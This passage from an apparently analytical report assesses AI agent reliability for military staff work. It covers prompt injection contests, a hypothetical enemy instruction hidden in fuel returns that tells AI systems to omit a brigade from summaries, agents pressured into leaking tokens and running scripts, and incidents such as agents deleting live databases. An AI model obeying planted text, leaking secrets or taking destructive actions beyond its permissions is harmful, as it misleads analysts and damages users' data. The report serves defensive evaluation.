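The second version of the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another agent, Seymour Cash, supervised it. For a while the two agents turned down discounts and special requests. Long then produced forged company papers and minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Cash's powers. The shop agent reported them to Cash as an apparent fraud. Cash told it to get confirmation from one of four named people and to accept no orders until then. But after more discussion with the shop agent, Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything in the shop was free again.

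The agents recognised the forgery and chose a sensible check, but no software enforced it. Long's papers would have failed if the checkout had accepted a price of zero only from a real manager's account. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the shop agent could lose track of its rules more easily because its context had filled up with conversation.

The trial makes current agents look weaker than they are. The models are now old and had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic's customers use, and the journalists risked nothing by trying to deceive the models.

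### Instructions hidden in an agent's reading

Long and Barry argued with the agent directly, but an attacker can influence an agent without talking to it. *Prompt injection* is text placed in an agent's input so that the model takes it for an instruction. An attacker can type the text into a chat (a direct attack) or hide it in an email, web page or document that the agent will read during a task (an indirect attack).

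Users and enemies can deceive an agent because rules, requests and emails all reach the model as text, with no reliable mark of which parts carry authority. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction to send out the company's recent internal messages.

### Contests between attackers and agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that Zou and colleagues ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their own rules in 44 simulated jobs. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, at least sometimes against every model. Direct attacks worked in 5.7 percent of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1 percent. Only about 3.4 percent of individual attempts worked, so people often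 needed several tries in a session.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that used only indirect attacks and required attackers to hide them from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an agent for urgent emails. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

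The newest comparable figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 test of Claude Opus 5 and other models on 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to that contest. An attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0 percent chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0 percent chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was testing its own product, but its figures for Sol are not far from OpenAI's. In Anthropic's test, a single attempt against Sol worked 3.1 percent of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own, different tests, indirect attacks worked 3.77 percent of the time and direct ones about 0.05 percent.

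In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concludes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

Some tasks can be more vulnerable than the average rate suggests. Anthropic also let an automated attacker make 200 attempts on each of 40 coding tasks. Only 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded on 13 of the tasks. If every attempt had had the same chance, at least one would have succeeded on about 27 tasks, so the successes were concentrated in the weaker tasks. An attacker who finds a weak task can keep returning to it. Adding software that scans incoming material for hidden instructions cut the number of tasks with a successful attack from 13 to 4.

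A perfect record doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. Willison (2026), a software developer, discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 failed. He agrees that such attacks have become much harder, but still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. Even if future attackers are no better than the ones who tried, 6,000 failures are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in 2,000.

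### When the enemy writes the reports

The contestants were volunteers with a few weeks, whereas an intelligence service could assign a paid team to one military system for years. Skill also matters a great deal. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of people had an outsized influence on the results, and that four individuals wrote all the attacks in four of the five most reusable groups. The average success rate of 464 people is therefore a poor guide to what the best few could do together.

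An enemy could also practise its attacks in private. Armed forces buy commercial models, and an enemy can usually rent the same ones or similar ones. It may not need to know which model a headquarters uses, because the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model in the contest, between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Once the enemy had a dependable attack, it could wait to use it until an offensive began.

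Civilian and military agents differ most in what they read. A delivery firm can keep its ordering agent away from strangers' email and lose very little, but an agent doing military intelligence work has to read intercepted messages, captured documents and social media posts, many of them written by the enemy.

Suppose an enemy brigade expects some of its laptops to be captured. It adds a line to its routine fuel returns telling any AI system to leave the brigade out of its summaries. The brigade can include this line in every return for a year with almost no effort. If an agent on the other side obeys it once, an analyst receives a summary that looks complete but omits the brigade. This is the email scenario from the 2026 contest, with a military unit in place of a contract deadline.

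The enemy can also lie to an agent. A false fuel return that places the brigade 50 kilometres from its real position contains no instruction, so software that looks for hidden instructions would let it through. The attack contests did not measure this kind of deception, which armies used on human analysts long before AI agents existed.

### Closed networks, vetted users and trained analysts

A military headquarters has protections that a newsroom vending machine lacked. The most important is probably the closed network, because it keeps attackers from seeing whether an attack worked. An enemy who plants text in a fuel return, for example, may never learn whether any agent read it. Contestants in 2026 saw the agent's earlier conversation, knew what action they had to trigger, and could see whether each attempt worked. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper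 bound for a single exchange, not an estimate of how often real attacks work. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

A closed network still has to take in material from outside, and for an intelligence agent that includes the enemy's own documents. Software can carry hostile text too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the servers connecting agents to tools that the company had flagged as suspicious, 22 percent contained prompt injection or similar manipulation of a tool's description. Ox Security sells protection against such threats. A contractor who copied one of these manipulated servers onto a closed network would copy the malicious instructions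 too. The network would stop a hijacked agent from sending secrets out, but the agent could still omit a brigade from a summary.

Vetting users removes many of the people who might attack an agent from inside, and those who remain can lose their careers for trying. This is an advantage over a chat channel full of journalists looking for a story. But the people who tricked the shop agent were also known employees using their own names, and most meant no harm. Soldiers may have better reasons to pressure an agent. If a supply agent shares out scarce pumps, a sergeant with six broken lorries will want to persuade it that his unit comes first, and he may see this as doing his job.

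Intelligence analysts learn to ask who produced a document and who benefits if they believe it. This gives them an advantage over most office workers in spotting deception, but it doesn't always protect them. In 1943 British intelligence left a body in Royal Marines uniform off the Spanish coast, carrying false letters that pointed to Allied landings in Greece and Sardinia. German intelligence judged the letters genuine, and the Allies landed in Sicily. An agent could make such a deception harder by comparing a document with thousands of others. It could also make deception easier if the analyst sees only the agent's summary, because the agent may have left out something, such as a fuel report, that would have made the analyst suspicious.

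### Why accidents and attacks need separate estimates

Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes a small experiment by the technology company AE Studio in which coding agents had to fix a bug while keeping a login token secret. When the agents could ask for help on an ordinary forum, they posted the token in 2 percent of trials and never ran an untrusted script. When 24 other agents on the forum demanded that they post the token and run the script in exchange for help, they posted the token in 15 percent of trials and ran the script in 24 percent. The exact figures deserve little weight because the tests came from an internal hackathon and two models accounted for most of the leaked tokens. But tests on the ordinary forum alone would not have shown that the agents sometimes run untrusted scripts.

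The same thing could happen in a headquarters. Suppose an intelligence agent reads 10,000 reports a month and accidentally drops 0.1 percent of them, or about ten, most of them unimportant. Now suppose the enemy wants to hide one particular movement and gets 15 tries at planting an instruction that would do it. If the agent resists as well as Opus 5 did in Anthropic's July test, the attack has a 2 percent chance of working, 20 times the accidental rate. If it resists only as well as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the chance is 20 percent, or 200 times the rate. Either way, the monthly total of lost reports hardly changes, so a supervisor who tracks only the total would probably not notice the attack.

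Civilian accident rates understate the military risk wherever an enemy can plant text that an agent will read, which is unavoidable in much intelligence work. They are a better guide to the risk from an agent that handles leave requests on a closed network, though someone should still check where its documents and software come from.

An evaluator can estimate an agent's accident rate by giving it a large sample of ordinary tasks and counting the errors. An attack rate has no stable value, because the enemy decides how often to try, changes methods when a defence works, and targets the report that matters most. One good attack may also work on every copy of an agent at once. A low accident rate can make an attack more attractive, since staff will have stopped checking an agent that is nearly always right.

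To estimate the attack rate, a headquarters could give a skilled team the same model, a copy of the surrounding software and several months to break it. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that thousands of successes may be one attack repeated, so the number of successful attacks would be a poor measure. It would be more useful to know how many different attacks the team found, how long the first one took, and whether anybody in the headquarters noticed.

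## How often agents fail in repeated tests and incident collections

An agent's accident rate is the number of tasks that went wrong divided by the number it attempted. Public records of civilian agents rarely include the number attempted. A Replit agent deleted a live database in July 2025, but nobody outside the company knows how many sessions its agents had completed by then without doing so. The incident is compatible with a rate of one deletion in 1,000 sessions, which would be a good reason to keep such agents out of a headquarters, and with one in 100 million, which would hardly matter.

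People also report some failures far more often than others. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a failure and a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the failures that reached it, one in 64 would reach the database.

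Sudden, dramatic failures with a vocal English-speaking victim, such as the Replit deletion, easily make it into incident collections. A wrong brake-inspection date in a maintenance record would probably never be included, because nobody would notice it.

Models also change so quickly that by the time anyone had collected enough failures of one to estimate its failure rate, many of its users would have moved to the next. The PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, and by July the developer in Antipov's report was using Claude Opus 5.

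### What the incident collections count

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced archive of news reports about harm from AI. Its editors combine reports of the same event into one entry. According to TIME, reported incidents rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because the media paid more attention.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 109 entries that the database gained between February and April 2026. Twenty-two concern scams that used faked videos or images, and seven, or about 6 percent, concern agents or other software workflows that went wrong. These shares depend on where the editors search, so they don't measure how much AI harm agents cause. Atherton, one of the editors, spent part of those months searching Balkan news sources for incidents that the database had missed, and several of the scams he added dated from 2023 and 2024. If he had searched developers'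 forums instead, the share of agent failures would probably have been higher.

The number of reports attached to an entry is also a weak indicator of the incident's importance. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a prolific contributor who stopped looking for more articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when time ran out. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page shows five reports for the Replit deletion, which could reflect the importance of the case or how much time a contributor had to search.

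The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles into events, and language models label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. An incident has caused harm, and a hazard could plausibly lead to it. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

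The OECD site lists about 19,533 incidents and hazards. This total is a poor count of failures because a hazard can be listed without any system malfunctioning. For example, one recent entry concerns warnings that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset values.

The OECD monitor writes the summary when it creates an entry, then adds articles to the entry for four days. A later correction may end up in a separate entry, which may be why the Replit entry still lists the data as permanently lost.

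The incidents the OECD counts have fallen as a share of all news about AI. But this share tracks journalists' attention, and news coverage does not grow in proportion to the number of agents in use.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) attempts the more useful comparison, between incidents and the use of AI, but two problems with the AI Incident Database make this difficult. Public interest in AI grows along with its use, so reports can rise even if failures per user do not. As AI becomes routine, journalists also lose interest in individual failures, so they report fewer of them. According to the study, this underreporting is probably much the larger effect, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

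Fame also distorts comparisons between companies' incident counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's models have many users and journalists write about them often, so the high count may not mean they are worse than a smaller company's.

For military staff work, the largest gap in incident collections is harm that builds up gradually. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that such harm rarely produces a single event to report. A stock record that differs a little more from the actual stock each month poses the same kind of problem.

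### Cyera's list of 188 cases

The data-security company Cyera has compiled a list that looks closer to what a headquarters needs, because it concentrates on damage by agents in businesses. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, the OECD, safety research, the security press and online forums. Cyera's researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant cases and sort them into groups, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases, including 188 in which an AI system did harm without an outside attacker.

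Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Two months later, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promoted the launch of Agent Guardian, a product for controlling agents. This interest doesn't make the cases false, but it is a reason to check how generously Cyera counted them.

The published categories contain 59 cases of poor access control, 22 of exposed data and 137 of "real-world damage". Halamish and Tokarev do not explain why these add up to 218 rather than 188. Some of their examples also fit the title poorly. One is the exposure of 3.7 million customer records from a chatbot at the retailer Sears, which they connect to misconfigured storage or access controls. Another is robotaxis that stopped in traffic. A month after the founder of PocketOS announced that its data had been recovered, they also wrote that the company had permanently lost some data.

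One user reported that he asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency trade and that it also moved nearly all of his available balance, about $1,446, into another of his trading accounts. A military finance office would face a similar risk if an agent could transfer money between accounts when its task concerned only one of them.

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate, because that also requires the number of agent sessions. If companies ran 19 million sessions in the period, 188 cases would mean about one in 100,000, but if they ran 1.9 billion, it would be about one in 10 million. Cyera found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which it links to the spread of coding agents. Cyera calls this period alarming, but if agent use grew faster than the number of cases, the average session became safer.

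The proportions within the list are not reliable either. The list includes 65 cases of deletion and 23 of "silent integrity failure", such as invented records that pass for real ones, but deletions are much easier to notice. Halamish and Tokarev think that their access and exposure categories are badly underreported.

A headquarters can still use an incident list to decide what to test. One well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, and a large collection may reveal commands or permissions that nobody had thought to restrict. But someone has to run the agent many times and count the failures to find out how often they happen.

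### Success on every attempt

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) did this for customer service. A language model plays the customer, for example a woman who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the shop's database. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the only correct outcome. The test has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and researchers can repeat each one as often as needed.

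Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. If every attempt has the same chance of success *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = p × p × … × p (k times) = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has about a 43 percent chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row, so it will fail at least once in more than half of all sets of eight attempts.

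Programmers had often used the opposite measure, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works. For the same agent, this is almost 100 percent over eight attempts. The measure suits a programmer who can test eight pieces of code and keep the one that runs, but not a supply officer ordering fuel, who can't send eight versions of the order and then choose the best.

GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, succeeded on about 61 percent of single attempts at the shop tasks and on all eight attempts about 25 percent of the time. If its chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2 percent of the time. The actual figure was much higher because GPT-4o could do some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

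If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of attempts and tries each task eight times independently, it will succeed all eight times on at least 43 percent of tasks. The share is 43 percent when every task is equally risky, and 90 percent when the agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. A headquarters could work with an agent whose failures are that predictable by giving the tenth task to a person, but it could do much less about an agent that fails at random.

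The test can score agents wrongly. An agent could break the rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass because the database ended up correct. Later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so some early agents lost marks for correct work. *CAST* (2026), a study of how to train agents for long tasks, still uses the test's measure.

### Whether reliability has kept up with capability

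The most thorough recent study is Princeton University's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

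The reliability score is separate from accuracy. It averages how consistently an agent gets the same result, how well it copes with changes in its instructions and tools, and how closely its stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones.

The agents coped well with broken tools but less well with reworded requests. Recent models were better at estimating how often they would be right overall, but on the general tasks they were no better at telling which answers were wrong. An officer on a busy staff would like to check only the answers that the agent marks as doubtful, and that works only if the wrong answers are among them.

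Agents may fail much less often than they did two years ago, even though the reliability score has risen slowly. The formula for consistent results gives a task a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, so a task that always fails scores 1, the same as a task that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of attempts at every task scores only 0.64, while one that always succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, despite making four times as many errors.

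The score also excludes the failures most like Replit's. Rabanser and colleagues measured rule violations separately, such as changing a booking without authority, because an average could hide a rare disaster. The newest models did markedly better on this measure, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation in every model. Based on this study, a headquarters has reason to worry about erratic results and some reason to expect fewer forbidden actions.

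A separate score for consistency is useful as long as agents fail at all, because the distinction between predictable and random failure still matters. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never made mistakes would not need one, since it would also be perfectly consistent, but they note that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks.

The study used one agent design for each set of tasks, relied on a language model to judge violations and included no attackers. It was also too small to measure rare violations well. Each model attempted each of the 26 airline tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. If a model broke no rules in 130 independent runs, its true violation rate could still be about 2 percent.

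Test conditions can also make failure rates much higher than ordinary users would see. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, under conditions unlike normal use.

### One serious error in 100,000 sessions

If an agent made a serious error in one session out of 100,000, an officer who ran ten sessions a day would wait about 27 years, on average, to see one, and would reasonably come to trust the agent. But an armed force has many officers, and over 1.1 million sessions, a count reported from early military use of AI, the same agent would make about 11 serious errors.

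The actual number would vary by chance, usually between 5 and 18. It could vary much more if the errors had a shared cause. For instance, an update that changed the format of a fuel table might produce all 11 errors in one morning.

The table shows how the expected number changes with the error rate. The last column shows how many test sessions an agent would have to complete without a serious error for an evaluator to be 95 percent confident that the agent's rate was no higher than the rate in that row.

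| Serious errors | Expected in 1.1 million sessions | Error-free test sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 110 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | about 3 million |

If a person needed five minutes to check each test session, 300,000 sessions would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Software can check tasks that have one correct outcome, as in τ-bench, but it can't check an intelligence summary this way. The sessions would also have to be repeated for each new model. To meet the Pentagon's policy of adopting new models within 30 days of release, evaluators would have to check 10,000 sessions a day.

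Eleven errors may be tolerable. If staff catch nine out of ten, about one gets through, and it may concern something minor, such as a leave roster. Most sessions may also be harmless because the agent can only read and summarise. If agents can change something that matters in only 1 percent of sessions, 11,000 sessions are risky, and at the same error rate the expected number of errors in them is about 0.1.

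A failure rate averaged over all sessions understates the danger of the risky ones if errors are concentrated there. An agent that edits databases, for example, has more opportunities to do damage than one that polishes emails. A headquarters should therefore count sessions separately for each kind of access, and not treat a million uneventful email sessions as evidence that the database agent is safe.

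### Whether newer models make old incidents irrelevant

Failure rates estimated from the failures of 2025 would probably be too high for the same tasks today. The newest models in the Princeton study broke fewer rules than older ones. The leading models now run a simulated vending business for a year without the breakdowns of 2025, and they are harder to hijack.

But failures of the same type have continued. Atherton's entries from early 2026 include a report that Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files. In another, Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while organising a desktop. The PocketOS deletion and the Claude Opus 5 case happened later in the year. These reports show that better models have not ended such failures, but they cannot show how much the rate has fallen.

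Some of the causes also lie outside the model. In the PocketOS incident, a more capable model would have had access to the same token. Crane, the company's founder, wrote in a post quoted by Live Science that the story was about an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds protections, not about "one bad agent or one bad API".

Improvement also changes how people use agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90 percent success rate can be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but an unacceptable replacement for that person. As agents improve, managers will be tempted to remove the review. They will also give agents more to do. If a new model makes a tenth as many serious errors per session and a headquarters runs twenty times as many sessions, the total number of serious errors doubles.

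A headquarters can find out whether an old incident still matters by recreating it. For the Replit case, an evaluator could set up a disposable database, instruct the agent not to change it, leave the agent's account able to do so, and have a query return an empty result. A thousand runs would show roughly how often a given model disobeys the instruction, and the evaluator could repeat them with each new release. The evaluator should change the names and details each time, because a newer model's training data probably includes accounts of the Replit incident, and the model may behave well only when the test resembles them.

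## What early military generative AI pilots reported

Armed forces have also tried language models on their own work, and the US Defense Department's trials are the best documented. Individual services ran small experiments from 2023, and in December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil to nearly all its personnel. Most of the public evidence is anecdotal. Users complained to reporters, officials praised the tools at conferences, and hardly anyone published error counts.

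### NIPRGPT, an experiment with 700,000 users

In August 2023 the Pentagon's digital and AI office set up Task Force Lima to study the risks and promising uses of generative AI, software that produces text, code or images. The task force issued early guidance for the whole department, and in late 2024 the office announced that it would wind Lima down, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. Because Lima was set up as a study, it left little evidence about how a chatbot performs in daily use.

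That evidence began with NIPRGPT, a chatbot the Air Force released in June 2024 and named after NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* explains that commercial chatbots were already popular, and leaders wanted troops to have an approved one before they put sensitive data into the others. More than 80,000 Air Force and Space Force personnel tried NIPRGPT within three months, and 700,000 people from across the department had used it by the end.

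The Air Force Research Laboratory built NIPRGPT as a temporary tool. The laboratory's AI lead, Amanda Bullock, called it "a research experiment" and hoped that commercial tools would far surpass it. In DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force's experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*, she listed three main uses after five months: summarising documents, drafting them and helping with code. The biggest problem she reported was a shortage of computing power, both at the laboratory and at its commercial suppliers.

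NIPRGPT also connected poorly to other software. One team used it to write code and to draft entries for Jira, a program that tracks work. Defense Acquisition (2025) reports that the team's systems were not designed for this, so somebody had to debug and refine the code by hand, using tools such as the basic text editor WordPad. The team still found the trial valuable. One advantage of the manual work was that a person handled the code before it ran.

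In April 2025 the Army blocked the NIPRGPT chatbot on its networks. The official who made the decision told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Army needed rules and safeguards before it used AI on real Army data. The Army's chief information officer added that staff who use an AI tool are still legally required to keep official records and answer freedom-of-information requests (Breaking Defense, 2025). Neither objection depended on how often the chatbot was wrong. Some AI companies also complained that the Air Force was wasting money on a product they already sold.

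NIPRGPT closed on 31 December 2025, months earlier than planned. Users had three weeks to move their work to GenAI.mil or another approved system. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that their chats and workspaces would become unavailable, that their files would not move automatically, and that the Air Force had provided no export tool. A memo told anyone with critical material stored only in NIPRGPT to export it or recreate it elsewhere. Finished memos and slides should already have been in official storage, so the material at risk was mostly drafts, prompts and reference files. Like PocketOS, these users depended on someone else's system for their only copy, although no agent malfunctioned in this case.

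### The Army's own chatbots

CamoGPT, one of the Army's two alternatives, began as an experiment in 2024 and attracted thousands of daily users. A small team ran it on open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. Its technical lead said in the Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* that a model made for the Army would handle acronyms and doctrine much better.

The second was the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which runs on Ask Sage and opened in May 2025. It could handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The Army used the workspace to write the launch announcement, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), whose headline calls the platform "revolutionary". The Pentagon's AI office later endorsed the workspace for joint headquarters.

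DefenseScoop (2026) found that the Army was keeping both tools after GenAI.mil arrived, while the Marine Corps was moving away from its older products and the Coast Guard was still improving its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton. Officials worried about duplicated effort, and running several similar tools does cost more, but it also keeps a fault in one model from reaching everyone. For about its first eight months, GenAI.mil offered chat only with Google's Gemini models, so a fault shared by those models could have affected more than a million people.

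### The launch of GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in his office wondered whether somebody had hacked them. The message was genuine, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a memo the same day telling everyone in the department to log in and start using the AI portal immediately. Arroyo (2025) notes in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that Hegseth described the portal as secure enough for controlled unclassified information.

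Opinions differed in the first week or so. One senior Army official thought Gemini was among the best models the Army had received, perhaps the best. An infantry corporal used it to write standing procedures for his company, and its output included points he had not considered. A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans got usable drafts, but they lacked the Army's doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop" (generic machine-written filler). An Air Force sergeant refused to use the portal until somebody explained which tasks it was for.

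Several people complained that they had received no training, although an official launch notice from Joint Base San Antonio mentions online training and says the tool reminds users to double-check its answers. The people who complained may not have known about the training. Similarly, users could switch off the tool's default use of stored web pages, which worried some service members, but a defence official told DefenseScoop that the average user would not know to look for the setting.

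Users also asked who could read their prompts and whether the companies would train models on them. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran, warned that people paste in planning details and internal emails to get better answers. He has a commercial interest because his company sells AI to the military, but several service members shared his concern.

These reactions come from a small number of people, most of them anonymous, who had used the portal for little more than a week. They are good evidence that the launch confused people, but they do not show whether Gemini's answers were worse than the drafts staff would otherwise have written.

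### 1.5 million users, but not every day

By February 2026 DefenseScoop was reporting 1.1 million unique users of GenAI.mil, and every service except the Coast Guard had made the platform its preferred one. In June the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, put the number at 1.5 million. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes these as daily users, while Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, describes them only as personnel using AI.

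The 1.5 million is almost certainly a running total of people who had used the portal at least once. It falls between the 1.2 million unique users an official reported in April and the 1.6 million people the Chief Digital and AI Office said had used GenAI.mil by late June. If 1.5 million people had used it daily, nearly everybody who had ever tried it would have come back every day. In September, a senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about 500,000 of them seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

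*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a weekly number larger than Mazol's total. Either one official misspoke or the two officials were counting different things, such as visits or accounts instead of people.

The starting point for these comparisons is also doubtful. Michael said that 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025, which makes growth since then look nearly nineteenfold, but 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT by then. The 80,000 may exclude military-run tools or count only regular users. The number of people who have ever tried GenAI.mil is about 2.4 times the number who ever tried NIPRGPT, which is still fast growth.

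### 100,000 agents that could not send an email

In the spring of 2026, GenAI.mil added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build agents without programming. The Next Web reported that staff built more than 100,000 agents in under five weeks. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, said in April that reaching that number had taken two weeks. By late June, the AI office claimed "hundreds of thousands" of agents.

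The 1.1 million sessions in the error calculation above come from these early weeks. That is about eleven sessions per agent, and use is probably very uneven, so many agents may have done little after their makers tried them out.

Most of these agents also seem to have been much weaker than the civilian agents that caused trouble. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the military's personnel recovery agency, described the tool as largely a way to build a customised chatbot. A user writes instructions, uploads reference documents and chats with the result. Schaeffer built an agent that wrote a news brief on personnel recovery every morning, but it could not email the brief to him or his team. Agents could not read email or search SharePoint, where many offices keep their files. They could use only public sources and uploaded documents.

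Schaeffer also complained that the document program "fails regularly", especially when he asked for tables or particular fonts. The portal could analyse survey results but could not turn them into a spreadsheet file, so users copied the text and built the spreadsheet themselves. Programmers who tried to link their own software to the portal through its new interface had frequent connection failures. GenAI.mil also kept no memory between chats. Schaeffer is one user writing about an early version, and he gave no failure rates, but his complaints are specific and he broadly supported the project.

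On 31 August the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to the portal. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists possible uses, such as reconciling supply updates and drafting transport requests. Claude was also originally listed for the portal, but Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Anthropic wanted contract terms prohibiting its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that a federal judge ruled illegal in August.

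The pilots have lacked computing power from the start. Bullock raised the problem in 2024, and in September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department still did not have the capacity. He wants to match model size to the job to keep costs down, which is sensible, but a smaller model may make more mistakes.

### Time saved and errors not counted

Officials have claimed large savings of time:

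| Task | Before | After | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber workflow, 101st Airborne Division | 100 hours | 15 hours | Capt. Ryan Hetrick |
| Spot report for the World Cup task force | about 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Capt. Ryan Hetrick |
| Report to Congress | 200 hours | 5 hours | Emil Michael |

Hetrick gave his two figures at a conference that MeriTalk covered. His team built the cyber agent in a tent at Fort Campbell, working alongside the soldiers who would use it. He also leads the GenAI.mil Task Force, which the Pentagon set up to speed adoption of the portal, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*. Michael oversees the portal, so neither man is a neutral judge of it.

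None of the three claims came with an error rate. The Next Web notes that the Pentagon has published no accuracy figures or quality assessment for GenAI.mil. Glassman said a short-staffed team had used the portal to write its best report to Congress in five years, but he did not name the report, so outsiders cannot check the claim. He doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the task to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with word processors.

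A tool's effect on a single task is much easier to measure than the full effect of a general tool. The spot-report agent saves about 18.5 minutes per report. Suppose a serious mistake in a report takes other people three hours to find and correct. Corrections would then use up nearly all the time saved if the agent added one such mistake to every ten reports, but very little of it if the agent added one to every thousand. An evaluator could take 200 events, have people write half of the reports by hand and half with the agent, and ask reviewers who don't know which is which to look for errors.

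The congressional report needs a different check because its length makes errors harder to find. Somebody has to compare each claim with its source documents. The time saved is impressive if the five hours include that comparison. If they cover only drafting, a reviewer or a reader in Congress still has to do part of the work.

### Battle plans in the DASH experiments

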